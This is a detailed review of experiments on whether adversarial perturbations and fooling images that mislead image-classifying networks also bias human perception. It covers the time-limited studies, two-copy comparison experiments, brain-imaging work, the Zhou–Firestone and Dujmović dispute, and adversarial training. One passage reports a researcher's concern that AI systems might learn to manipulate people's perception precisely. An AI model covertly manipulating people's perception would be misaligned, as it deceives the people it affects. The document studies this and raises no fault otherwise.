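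They also tried to make the networks' input more like a person's. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, so they added a layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, using measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The attack's gradient passed through this layer, which steered the perturbations towards detail the eye could see.

Thirty-eight people took part. On each trial they looked at a cross, saw a photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, and then saw ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. They had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. The short display and the patterns that followed made the task harder and limited the time for signals to travel back from higher to lower visual areas, a kind of feedback that the ten networks lacked.

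People saw some photographs unaltered and others with a perturbation of up to 32 intensity levels out of 255, which was large enough to notice. A third set had the same perturbations flipped upside down. Flipping preserves a perturbation's size, colours and contrast but breaks its alignment with the picture, and it removed nearly all the effect on networks. If people made more errors only because the perturbation was ugly or distracting, the flipped version should have caused just as many.

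Most people were less accurate with the aligned perturbation than with either comparison:

| Classes | People tested | Less accurate than with clean photographs | Less accurate than with flipped perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The difference from the flipped version was clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later analysed the same experiment and estimated that errors rose by 4 to 9 percentage points on average. That range may be a little too narrow, because the analysis treats 91 results from only 38 people as independent.

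In another condition, neither of the labels offered was correct. People might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "dog" or "cat", and have to choose between those two labels. Half of the perturbations aimed at each label, so someone who always pressed "dog" would match the target half the time. In all three groups of classes, people chose the target significantly more often than that. The preference was clear in the fastest third of answers but not in the slowest third. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered faster when the perturbation had made them more confident. Slow answers may also be guesses by people who had seen little.

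This condition gives better evidence than the error rates do that the perturbation pushes people toward a particular answer. A perturbation that merely spoils the picture of an aeroplane should not make it look more like a dog than a cat. However, the researchers allowed changes of up to 40 levels here, and viewers still saw the images only briefly.

### What the errors leave open

Veerabadran and colleagues list three weaknesses in the comparison of error rates. With only two answers available, an increase in "cat" responses to a picture of a dog may mean that the picture looks less like a dog rather than more like a cat. The budget of 32 levels is also larger than most attacks on networks use. Finally, an aligned perturbation may cover parts of the picture that people need, such as the outline of an ear, while the flipped one covers parts they don't need.

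To examine the last possibility, Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with aligned perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. They accept that hidden details could therefore account for some of the original effect. The 4.6-point gap is close to the lower end of their estimate for hurried viewers, so some of the effect remained without the time limit, at least for cats and dogs.

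The original team had described the effect as mostly vanishing with longer viewing. Slides by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* illustrate this with one altered picture of a spider. Four of the six people who glimpsed it called it a snake, but none of the 13 who could look for longer did. One of the four who glimpsed the unaltered spider also called it a snake. The researchers chose this picture because it had worked well, and the numbers are tiny, so the larger experiment without a time limit is the better guide. In that experiment, people usually got the right answer but still made some extra errors.

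### Comparing two copies of one picture

In three further experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used small perturbations and let participants look for as long as they wanted. In each trial, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named thing, answering questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both copies showed the same object, so recognising it did not help people choose.

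The perturbations had budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. The researchers computed them on six networks at once. They also optimised them to survive random rotation, resizing and shifting, because participants at home would use different screens and sit at different distances. About 390 people took part in each experiment, roughly 100 for each class or pair of classes. Each person completed 96 real trials and eight checks with obvious answers. The researchers stopped anyone who failed one check, or two in Experiment 4, and discarded their data.

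The designs differ in which copies people compared:

| Experiment | The two copies | What the design deals with | What it leaves open | Choices above 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | The question is a natural one | One copy may just be sharper or blurrier | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | Another object with a "cat" perturbation, and with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Both perturbations have the same size and statistics | One copy may look more distorted | 5 to 7 |
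| 4 | Another object with a "cat" perturbation, and with a "truck" perturbation | A general preference for one copy cancels out | People may interpret an odd question differently | 5 to 7 |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets. The bias grew with the budget and was above chance for every class tested, although it was stronger for some classes than others.

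Mirroring the perturbation is a stricter control than turning it upside down, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to be more alike than the top and bottom. The two copies may still not look equally distorted. In a separate test, the aligned copies looked more distorted, but this did not explain which copy people had chosen as more cat-like.

Experiment 4 provides the strongest evidence because people answered two different questions about the same pairs of images. In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like copy of a picture, such as an omelette, and in others the more truck-like copy. If the "cat" perturbation hid a detail or blurred the picture, a participant who always chose the clearer copy would agree with the networks on one question and disagree on the other, scoring 50% overall. To score higher, people must change their choice at least some of the time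 when the question changes.

The design does not show what kind of cue people used. A perturbation towards "elephant" might add a faint grey tint, for example, and one towards "clock" a faint curve. People could then choose correctly by association, without seeing anything like an elephant or a clock. Dujmović and colleagues made a similar objection to experiments with fooling images, where people can make educated guesses from superficial features. Such cues would still be in the image and relevant to the label, but people could use them without recognising objects the way networks do.

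Veerabadran and colleagues checked several other explanations for the bias. It did not appear to come from a few unusual pictures, and people were not noticeably more sensitive to perturbations that stood out more, as measured by a version of SSIM. Shuffling the data removed the effects, as expected if they depended on matching each choice to the right perturbation.

Pairs that had a stronger effect on a network not used to make them also tended to bias people's choices more. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These are weak, but the human scores are noisy. If the trials were spread evenly, only about 24 people judged each pair at each budget, so chance would move a pair's score by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The true relationship is probably stronger than these correlations suggest, though they give no reason to think it is very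 strong.

### A reliable bias and a changed percept

With a budget of 2 levels, people in Experiment 4 chose the copy that matched the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. In signal detection terms, the sensitivity behind a choice between two pictures is:

d′ = √2 · z(proportion of matching choices)

The formula includes √2 because the viewer compares two noisy impressions instead of judging one. It gives about 0.07 for people and 1.5 for the network, roughly a twentyfold difference. The conversion is only rough, because a network normally gives the same answer for the same picture, so its errors do not come from the kind of noise the formula assumes.

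Such a small bias can be statistically reliable because the experiment had so many trials. If each person saw equal numbers of pairs at the four budgets, then 24 of those pairs had a budget of 2. A bias of 52% means that the average person matched the networks on about 12.5 of the 24, instead of the 12 expected by chance. Across 389 people that is over 9,000 trials, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the average is above 50%, but weak evidence about whether any particular person is susceptible.

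Inattention cannot explain most of the gap between people and networks. Any participants who weren't paying attention would have pulled the result towards 50%, but even if people had guessed on half of all trials, they would have matched the perturbation on only 54% of the others.

Participants still made few errors when they classified single altered images, even at a budget of 16. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that people still see the original object clearly, and that participants typically felt their choices between copies were arbitrary. A side-by-side comparison can reveal a shift in the evidence for "cat" that is far too small to make anyone mistake an omelette for a cat.

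People may not notice the smallest perturbations. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), a paper on perturbations that protect people's photographs from image generators, reports a test of how visible its perturbations were. Participants were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4 levels, about what guessing would give in the three-option task, and 61% of the time at a budget of 8. Perturbations made by another method may be easier or harder to see, but the results at budgets of 2 and 4 probably reflect changes that most participants could not have identified, while those at 8 and 16 may partly reflect visible ones.

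People can often make better-than-chance choices from information they are not aware of using, so their sense of guessing does not invalidate the 52% preference, but it does limit what the preference means. Both pictures still look like omelettes, which is far from what Wichmann and Geirhos asked for, a tiny perturbation that would make people call bananas a crocodile.

Some of the researchers are nonetheless worried about manipulation. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a member of the team, treats the effect as a hint that AI systems might learn to target people's brains with precision. He showed the audience one pair of images with a perturbation budget of 2 and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the copy perturbed towards "cat". That is a much larger bias than in the experiments, but it comes from a single pair, and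 people in an audience can see how others vote.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a weak effect on individuals can be reliable across a population. They ask whether a perturbation could make a politician's photograph seem more trustworthy, but they did not test this. Their participants read a question that named the target and then compared two copies of a picture. Someone scrolling past a photograph has no second copy to compare and no question to answer, so the experiments give no estimate of how much a perturbation would change anyone's opinion in ordinary life.

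### Which networks' perturbations work better

If people and networks respond to the same patterns, perturbations made with some kinds of network may affect people more than perturbations made with other kinds. Veerabadran and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which they call self-attention networks after the operation that relates distant parts of a picture. The two models were trained on the same data and correctly labelled 86.3% and 86.6% of ImageNet test photographs, so differences in training data or accuracy are unlikely to explain the results.

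In a repeat of Experiment 4, people followed the convolutional perturbations on 51.5% of trials and the self-attention ones on 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. Its 396 participants saw two copies of a photograph, one perturbed by each kind, both towards the same target and with a budget of 16. When asked which copy looked more like the target, they chose the self-attention one about 60% to 63% of the time, a much larger preference than in the repeat of Experiment 4.

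The self-attention perturbations looked more structured and tended to follow edges in the original photograph. To measure this, the researchers smoothed each perturbation while preserving strong edges, then ran a standard edge detector, which found more edges in the self-attention perturbations. People tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had more edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge counts explain less than 3% of the variation in choices.

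Veerabadran and colleagues link this to reliance on shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, their self-attention model relied on shape somewhat more often than their convolutional model did (46.9% versus 41.7%). People rely heavily on shape, so perturbations that alter contours could plausibly affect them more.

Experiment 5 is less convincing than Experiment 4 because both copies were altered toward the same target. People may have preferred the copy with more visible structure, whatever they were asked to look for. The researchers found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but people could still have preferred clearer lines. Asking about an unrelated target as well would help test this. If people chose the self-attention copy just as often when asked which looked more like a lorry, their preference would have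 little to do with resemblance to a cat.

Other evidence is mixed on which kind of network is closer to people. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the answer changed with the strength of the distortion.

### Brain responses without changed judgments

A perturbation could affect the brain without affecting what people report. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) looked for such an effect in 14 people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. They saw 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects for 300 milliseconds each. Every picture appeared in four versions: clean, with random noise, and with a perturbation from each of two attacks that made the network VGG-19 label it a gibbon.

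Brains and the network have no units in common, so the researchers compared them indirectly. For each visual area, they calculated how much the activity patterns differed between every pair of pictures, which produced a 48-by-48 table. They made similar tables from the activations in VGG-19's layers and then measured how well the two sets of tables matched.

The brain's table for the attacked pictures correlated with the network's table for the clean pictures in several visual areas, including early ones. The tables for clean pictures and for pictures with random noise did not. Han and colleagues infer from this that early visual areas may represent computed perturbations differently from random noise, and suggest that a later stage corrects for them before they reach awareness.

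The pattern is odd, though, because brain responses to clean pictures should match the network's responses to those pictures at least as well as responses to altered ones do. They did not, which suggests that the measurements were very noisy, and the researchers mention the low signal-to-noise ratio of fMRI. The result is better read as tentative evidence of a difference between types of perturbation than as evidence that the brain encoded "gibbon".

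People's judgments were unaffected. During the scans, they pressed a button whenever a picture was in the same category (animate or inanimate) as the one before it. Accuracy was 97.5% for clean pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. Average response times ranged from 0.66 to 0.68 seconds.

However, the task was too easy to detect a small bias. A gibbon is an animal, so a face that looked slightly more like one would still be animate. To make an error on the objects, someone would have to mistake something like a tool for a living thing. The statistical test also treated each participant's four scores as coming from different people, which made it less sensitive. The unchanged scores therefore agree with Veerabadran and colleagues' finding that people still name altered pictures correctly, and do not contradict the small bias they found in side-by-side comparisons.

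Veerabadran and colleagues hold that a perturbation can affect behaviour only if it changes the brain's response. Such a change does not guarantee an effect, because the brain can register a pattern that has no influence on a decision.

### Shared statistics or a faint trace

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle higher-order statistics of natural images. These statistics describe arrangements of many pixels, such as short edges that line up to form a contour, rather than the brightness of single pixels or the relationship between two. Since both convolutional and self-attention networks produced perturbations that swayed people, the researchers argue that the likeness cannot come mainly from a network's wiring resembling the brain's. People and both kinds of network share exposure to the patterns in natural scenes.

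This argument by elimination is reasonable, but the experiments did not isolate any particular statistic. Nobody removed one kind of pattern from the perturbations to see whether the bias disappeared. The edge counts come closest to identifying a specific feature, but they explain little.

A sceptic could accept all these results and argue that a perturbation may consist mostly of patterns that matter only to networks, with a trace of something people can use. That trace would be enough to produce a preference of 52%, and people who chose the altered copy as more cat-like would be right, because it would contain slightly more of what makes cats look like cats. On this view, the experiments show that the attacks are not entirely meaningless to people, but nothing that people and networks share explains most of the attacks' effect on networks. The gap between 52% and 85.3% favours this reading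 over the claim that people and networks are fooled in the same way.

The way the perturbations were made may also have strengthened the trace. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that attacks designed to work on many networks and from many viewpoints sometimes look more meaningful to people. In an informal demonstration with one cat that already resembled a dog, the dog-like appearance faded as they used fewer networks. They also suspected that the retina-like blurring layer was important, but the 2023 experiments found no large, reliable increase in the bias from it. A perturbation made to fool a single network, such as the one that got bananas classified as a "crocodile", might contain less information that people can use.

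The nearest independent test, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), fits this idea. People saw single altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. Perturbations from a standard network, ResNet50, barely reduced their accuracy and did not make them choose the target category more often. The perturbations were at least as large as those in the Google experiments. Gaziv and colleagues allowed a total change of up to 30 in the L2 norm, while shifting every value of a 256-by-256 picture by 16 levels gives about 28.

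The two studies do not contradict each other, because they differ in two ways. Gaziv and colleagues used one kind of network instead of several, and their participants could name the animal actually in the picture. A faint bias that appears when people compare two copies of an omelette picture could easily go undetected when the right answer is obvious and available. To find out which difference matters, researchers would have to test perturbations from one network and from a group of networks in both tasks.

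No independent laboratory appears to have repeated Experiments 2 to 4 between 2024 and 2026, so the results for small perturbations still rest on one team's data, which are public. Researchers have moved towards networks trained to resist attack, because perturbations made using these networks affect people much more strongly. In late 2026, Reznik and colleagues still described ordinary adversarial examples as looking unchanged to people, and the studies they cited for effects on human behaviour all involved adversarially trained networks.

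## Whether people can tell what a network sees in a meaningless image

A perturbed photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so it is hard to tell how much the perturbation alone looks like anything. Fooling images avoid this problem because they have no object underneath. If people can work out which label a network gave a fooling image, the image probably contains something that both people and the network associate with that label. Two teams of psychologists have tested whether people can do this, partly on the same images, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

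Most of the images come from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), which made them with an evolutionary algorithm. For each ImageNet label, the algorithm stored the image to which AlexNet had so far given the highest probability of that label. It repeatedly made a random change to one of the stored images and kept the new version for any label on which it scored higher than the stored image. In one version, every pixel could change separately, and the results look like television static. In the other, a small formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, curves and repeated shapes. AlexNet's median confidence in the patterned images was 88% after 5,000 rounds. For the static, it was only 22% after 20,000 rounds, although the images for 45 labels reached at least 99%.

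Nguyen and colleagues hoped to produce recognisable pictures, but concluded that many of the results were completely unrecognisable to people. They did not test this with people, and they noticed that many of the patterns make sense once one knows the label. For example, the "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combines orange with the blue of water. They explained that the evolutionary algorithm only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not every feature of the object.

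### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone told people about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess which answer it had given. They ran eight experiments online, with 200 people in each of the first seven and 400 in the last. Besides the patterned images and the static, they used handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a surface texture that makes a network misname them from several angles.

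In the table, "average agreement" is the share of images on which a typical person chose the network's label. Most of these averages come from the later reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues.

| Images | Choice | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterned images | Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74% | 50% |
| The same 48 | Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 62% | 50% |
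| The same 48 | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10% | 2% |
| The same 48 | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10% | 2% |
| 8 static images | Which image fits a given label | 81% | 100% | 29% | 12.5% |
| 100 altered digits | Which wrong digit the network read | 89% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 22 photographs with a noise patch | Network's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73% | 50% |
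| 106 rendered objects | Network's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 60% | 50% |

People choosing from 48 labels did equally well whether they were guessing a machine's answer or saying what the picture was. In both cases they were probably choosing the label that fitted best, without any special insight into machines.

Some of the images contain fairly obvious clues. The inventors of the noise patches noticed that they sometimes look like tiny versions of the target object, so people who chose the target may have seen the resemblance. The static images often have a small blob near the middle. People got better at these over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that practice helps. But all eight images stayed on display, so people could also have improved by ruling out the ones they had already used.

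### What it takes to count as agreeing

The figure of about 90% for the 48-label task is the share of people who chose the network's label more often than a guesser would on average, not the share of choices that matched the network's. Someone guessing on 48 images, with 48 labels each time, would get one match on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one.

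Pure guessing satisfies this rule surprisingly often:

P(no match) = (47/48)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.364

P(exactly one match) = 48 × (1/48) × (47/48)⁴⁷ ≈ 0.372

P(two or more) ≈ 1 − 0.364 − 0.372 = 0.264

Share counted as agreeing ≈ 0.264 + ½ × 0.372 = 0.45

If participants were blindfolded, 45% of them would still count as agreeing with the network, as Dujmović and colleagues point out. The real figures of 88% and 90% are far higher, which rules out blind guessing. But a person who matched the network on an average of only one image in 15 would have about a 90% chance of counting as in agreement. None of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on as many as half of the images.

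Firestone was one of the reviewers of Dujmović and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife*, which published the exchange. He compared the dispute to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the claim is false, even though the figure doesn't show how much anyone lost. He added that a baseline of 45%, instead of the 50% most readers would assume, makes the result slightly stronger. Both points are correct. Counting the people who scored above chance is a reasonable way to answer the claim that the images mean nothing to anyone, but average agreement better measures how alike people and networks are.

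They also disagreed about which claim was at issue. Firestone said that he and Zhou had set out only to show that the images were not "totally unrecognizable", and that Nguyen had since told them the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's paper had said only that such images were possible, and had described some recognisable ones. They quoted stronger language from Zhou and Firestone, including "surprisingly universal agreement". The reanalysis supports the modest claim, since average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, but not the stronger wording.

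Agreement also varied widely between images. In the 48-label task, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, while a few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", look like what the label names. For three-quarters of the images, the network's label was not the one people chose most often. Its average rank was ninth out of 48, which is higher than expected for meaningless images but lower than expected for images that people recognise. Zhou and Firestone had reported the same data more favourably: the network's label was among people's five most common choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

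### A shared cue or a shared idea of the object

People could get these scores without recognising anything, if a cue such as colour or curvature lets them rule out most of the labels. Suppose that on 54% of the images a cue narrows the choice to six of the 48 labels, including the network's, and that people guess among these. On the other images they guess among all the labels they are offered. Their agreement would then be:

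With 48 labels: 0.54 × 1/6 + 0.46 × 1/48 ≈ 0.10

With two labels: 0.54 × (1 − ½ × 5/47) + 0.46 × ½ ≈ 0.74

(5/47 is the chance that the random alternative also fits the cue.) These are the scores in the table. So 74% and 10% are compatible with each other, and with people never seeing a bagel in the golden blob. This does not prove that people guess in this way, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit two results.

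Zhou and Firestone considered this possibility, so they also asked people to choose between the network's first and second choices. People tended to favour the first choice on 71% of the images, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people can appreciate "deeper features" of the images. Dujmović and colleagues object that AlexNet gave its first choice over 99% confidence, so its second choice was far behind and might not fit the image well. People's scores support this objection. They scored 62%, which is what they would score if half of the second choices fitted no better than random labels (74%) and the other half fitted exactly as well as the first choices (50%).

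In their first experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used alternative labels that were harder to rule out. One image has a fluorescent orange curve, and people could label it "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp", all of which suit an orange curve. With labels like these, people agreed with the network only slightly more often than chance. AlexNet also had all four labels available, but it assigned "volcano" with near certainty.

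Firestone objected that the researchers had picked labels they themselves thought suited the images, and then found that other people agreed. The researchers accepted that this was a danger, and they do not claim that agreement would fall to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people can use the cue to tell what kind of label to consider, but usually not which one to pick.

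In their second experiment, Dujmović and colleagues tested whether people and AlexNet represent objects, such as tile roofs, in similar ways. If they do, any image that AlexNet confidently labels a tile roof should remind people of one. For ten labels, the researchers asked 100 people which of the five images Nguyen and colleagues had bred for each label looked most and least like the object. New participants then chose among four labels for each image. They agreed with the network far more often than chance on the most convincing images and less often than chance on the least convincing ones, although AlexNet was over 99% confident about both sets. Dujmović and colleagues report that swapping one tile roof image for another reduced agreement from 75% to about 17%.

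Choosing the least convincing images guarantees a low score, as Firestone complained, and he and Zhou had predicted that the method would produce both readable and unreadable images. The low score is therefore unsurprising. But AlexNet's confidence was just as high for images in which people found nothing relevant, so the network must identify tile roofs partly by features that people do not use.

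It is also unclear whether people and AlexNet used the same cue when they agreed on an image. Someone may choose "volcano" because of the orange, while the network responds to something else in the picture. The best evidence of a common cue comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who removed some of the repeated shapes from their patterns by hand. AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so these visible shapes contributed to its answer. A full test would alter the colour or shape that people say they relied on and check whether people and the network both change their answers.

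Zhou and Firestone also think the network's error is less strange than it seems because a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and a classifier that must choose a label can't make this distinction. Nguyen and colleagues partly tested this idea by retraining AlexNet with an extra category for fooling images. When they bred new patterned images to fool the retrained network, its median confidence reached only 12%, down from 88% before retraining. But it also assigned the new category to 45 of 70 pictures from a website where people breed images by choosing the ones they like, although many such pictures are recognisable. It had apparently learned the style of the patterns more than their lack of meaning. The extra category didn't help a network that classifies digits, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The lack of a "none of these" option therefore explains some of the errors,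 but probably not all of them.

### Images that people cannot read

Two of the remaining three experiments tested whether there are images on which people no longer agree with the network. One added fooling images evolved on a network that classifies handwritten digits. People chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement. They agreed with the network on 26% of the images evolved for ImageNet labels. For digits, they agreed on 13.5% of the patterned images and 10.4% of those that looked like television static.

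The 13.5% average is reliably above chance. Dujmović and colleagues attribute it largely to people's preference for answering "0" or "1", but that preference would not raise the average. Each digit was the network's label for one of the ten patterned images, so someone who always said "0" would match exactly one image in ten, the rate expected by chance. People and the network probably do agree slightly, perhaps because, as Nguyen and colleagues observed, images that the network classifies as a 1 tend to have vertical bars.

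Agreement varied greatly between images in these tests. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019) found that agreement ranged from 5% to 59% for patterned images with ImageNet labels. People's confidence in their answers was also well below the network's 99.6%. The two are hard to compare, though. Zhou and Firestone point out that counting people's choices as votes and applying the softmax formula that networks apply to their scores could also produce high confidence.

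In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used the gradient to change random pixels until AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, assigned them a label with over 99% confidence. People saw three of these images and five photographs of the target object, and chose the image that matched the photographs. Agreement was at chance (33%) for both networks, and no image was reliably above chance.

Firestone accepted this result. He argues that the network detects fine differences between pixels that human eyes cannot resolve, so people fail because of their eyesight, not because they have a different idea of the object. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that eyesight is the main reason people and networks disagree. The same breeding method produced both readable and unreadable patterned images, and other attacks fool networks with changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or an unusual pose.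 Firestone agreed with them about the patterned images. The question is still open for the static, but magnifying or blurring the pixels so that people and networks receive the same detail could settle it.

Low agreement between people and networks matters less because networks often disagree among themselves too, as Nguyen and colleagues found. When they bred images on GoogLeNet, AlexNet gave the same label to only 21% of them. When they bred images on AlexNet, GoogLeNet matched 17%. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights agreed on 64%.

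After the reviewers raised this problem, Dujmović and colleagues added a fifth experiment to address it. They searched 10,000 bred images and used 20 that at least nine of ten networks had given the same label. When the alternative labels were random, people again chose the networks' label more often than chance. When the alternatives were based on what 20 other people had called the images, they chose it slightly less often than the 25% expected from guessing. So the features that led the networks to agree were still not the ones that stood out to people.

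This is good evidence that agreement among networks trained on the same photographs doesn't reliably predict what people see, but the design probably exaggerates the gap between networks and people. One of the researchers had first removed any image that plainly showed the object, and those were the images on which people and networks were most likely to agree. The competing labels also came from people's suggestions, so other people were bound to find them attractive.

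Zhou and Firestone had proposed, in their "knowable noise" conjecture, that people will tend to judge an attack's results to resemble the target if the attack is visible, works on several accurate networks and survives changes such as rotation. The fifth experiment is compatible with this if "resemble" means only that the target fits better than a random label. It counts against a stronger version, in which people would find the target the most fitting label.

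### Brain responses to noise and to altered photographs

In *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar disagreement in brain activity. They made two counterparts for each of 40 ordinary photographs. One was a noise-like image that AlexNet gave the same label as the photograph, with over 99% confidence. The other was the photograph with faint noise added, so that people still recognised it but AlexNet gave it a wrong label.

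Three people, one of them an author of the study, viewed all 120 images in an fMRI scanner. Like Han and colleagues in the gibbon study, the researchers tabulated the differences between activity patterns. They made one table for each type of image and compared it with the table for the ordinary photographs. In all five visual areas of all three people, the altered photographs matched the originals better than the noise-like images did. The noise-like images matched the originals better than chance in only four of the 15 comparisons.

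AlexNet's internal activity was more like the brain's than its answers were. In its first six layers, as in the brain, the altered photographs were closer to the originals than the noise-like images were. The seventh layer showed no clear difference, and the noise-like images were closer only in the output layer. Zhang and colleagues find it astonishing that no earlier layer represented a noise-like image and its photograph similarly, even though AlexNet gave both the same label.

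It is less puzzling if the final step uses only a small part of the information in the seventh layer. A noise-like image can then get the label "goldfish" by matching goldfish photographs on the few features that count towards that label, while differing from them in every other respect. Such a match would barely show up in the comparison of whole activity patterns. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion that a fooling image needs only the features that distinguish a class from others.

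The brain results are less informative about the dispute over cues. An altered photograph has almost the same pixels as the original, so early visual areas should respond to both in much the same way whether or not the person recognises the object. The weak match for noise-like images is expected if people saw no objects in them, but it doesn't rule out a faint shared cue. The participants only decided whether each image showed an animal. Asking them to choose between labels side by side might have revealed a preference that didn't show up in the scans.

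### Newer networks

Nearly all of this evidence concerns AlexNet or other networks from the 2010s trained on ImageNet. No published study appears to have repeated the label-guessing task with a current general-purpose model, so nobody knows whether people would agree with such a model more often.

Fooling images still work on at least some later networks. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes images that CLIP scores as good matches for the titles of famous artworks. Blurring different parts of such an image showed that the information behind its high scores was spread across the whole picture. The scores were also quite sensitive to cropping, unlike those for an object visible in one part of a scene. The study does not report asking people what they saw in the images, so it leaves open whether the images contain cues that people could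 use.

In a pilot, Borji asked five people to label small photographs that he had altered heavily while keeping ResNet-18's label the same. At the two highest levels of alteration, people gave the right label on 8% to 9% of trials. But these figures come from only 35 judgments, and people answered "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. Zhou and Firestone's participants had to pick a label, and might have scored much lower if they could also have answered "cannot tell". About three of the roughly seven answers that named an object in Borji's pilot were right, but seven answers are far too few to show whether people could have used a remaining cue.

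Borji used CLIP as a substitute for human viewers, and it still identified 24% of the most heavily altered small photographs, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Other networks found images made with a small vision transformer harder to recognise than those made with ResNet-18, so changing a network's design does not necessarily make its fooling images more meaningful to other observers. Testing whether this is also true of people would require a larger version of the pilot, with a forced choice between closely competing labels.

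## Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

Perturbations calculated on standard networks can slightly bias people who compare two copies of a picture, but people still name each copy correctly. Large enough perturbations calculated on adversarially trained networks make most people report a different animal from the one in the original photograph. People and these networks must therefore respond to some of the same features. It is less clear that these people are making a mistake.

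### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make a network's average loss on its training photographs small. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training first alters each photograph to make the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In the notation of Bartoldson and colleagues, the goal is:

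min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y its label, δ the perturbation, ε the budget, f_θ the network and E the average over the training data. The attacker maximizes the loss by choosing the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the defender chooses weights that minimize the resulting loss. Nobody can calculate the maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few gradient steps on every photograph. With ten steps, one round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

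As a simplified example, suppose that cats and dogs differ in the shape of their ears and in a faint texture. Turning a cat's ears into a dog's requires a perturbation with an L2 norm of 10, while changing the texture requires a norm of only 1. A standard network uses both features because both predict the label. An attacker limited to perturbations with a norm of up to 3 can replace the texture but can move the ears less than a third of the way. During adversarial training, the texture therefore consistently indicates the wrong class, and the network lowers its loss by ignoring it. Changing the network's prediction from cat to dog then requires changing the ears.

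*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) makes the argument more generally. A network with a low loss for every allowed perturbation must be insensitive to those perturbations, as people presumably are. The gradients of such networks follow edges and other visible features, whereas those of standard networks look like noise.

The effect does not seem to depend on one training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, explain that changing a picture to raise a standard network's score for some class usually produces a grainy copy of the original, while doing the same with an adversarially trained network produces a picture that resembles the class. They found the same resemblance with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by having it label many noisy copies of a picture and choose the most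 common label.

The resemblance also depends on the size of the perturbation. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows perturbations with clear features of the new class, but their size limit was much larger than the one used in training. A robust network's prediction mostly stays the same within the training limit, so an attacker has to go well beyond that limit to change it.

### Changing which animal people see

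Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of the network ResNet50 to calculate perturbations. One was the standard network, whose perturbations had almost no effect on people. They trained the other three adversarially, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each photograph got an untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other animal categories.

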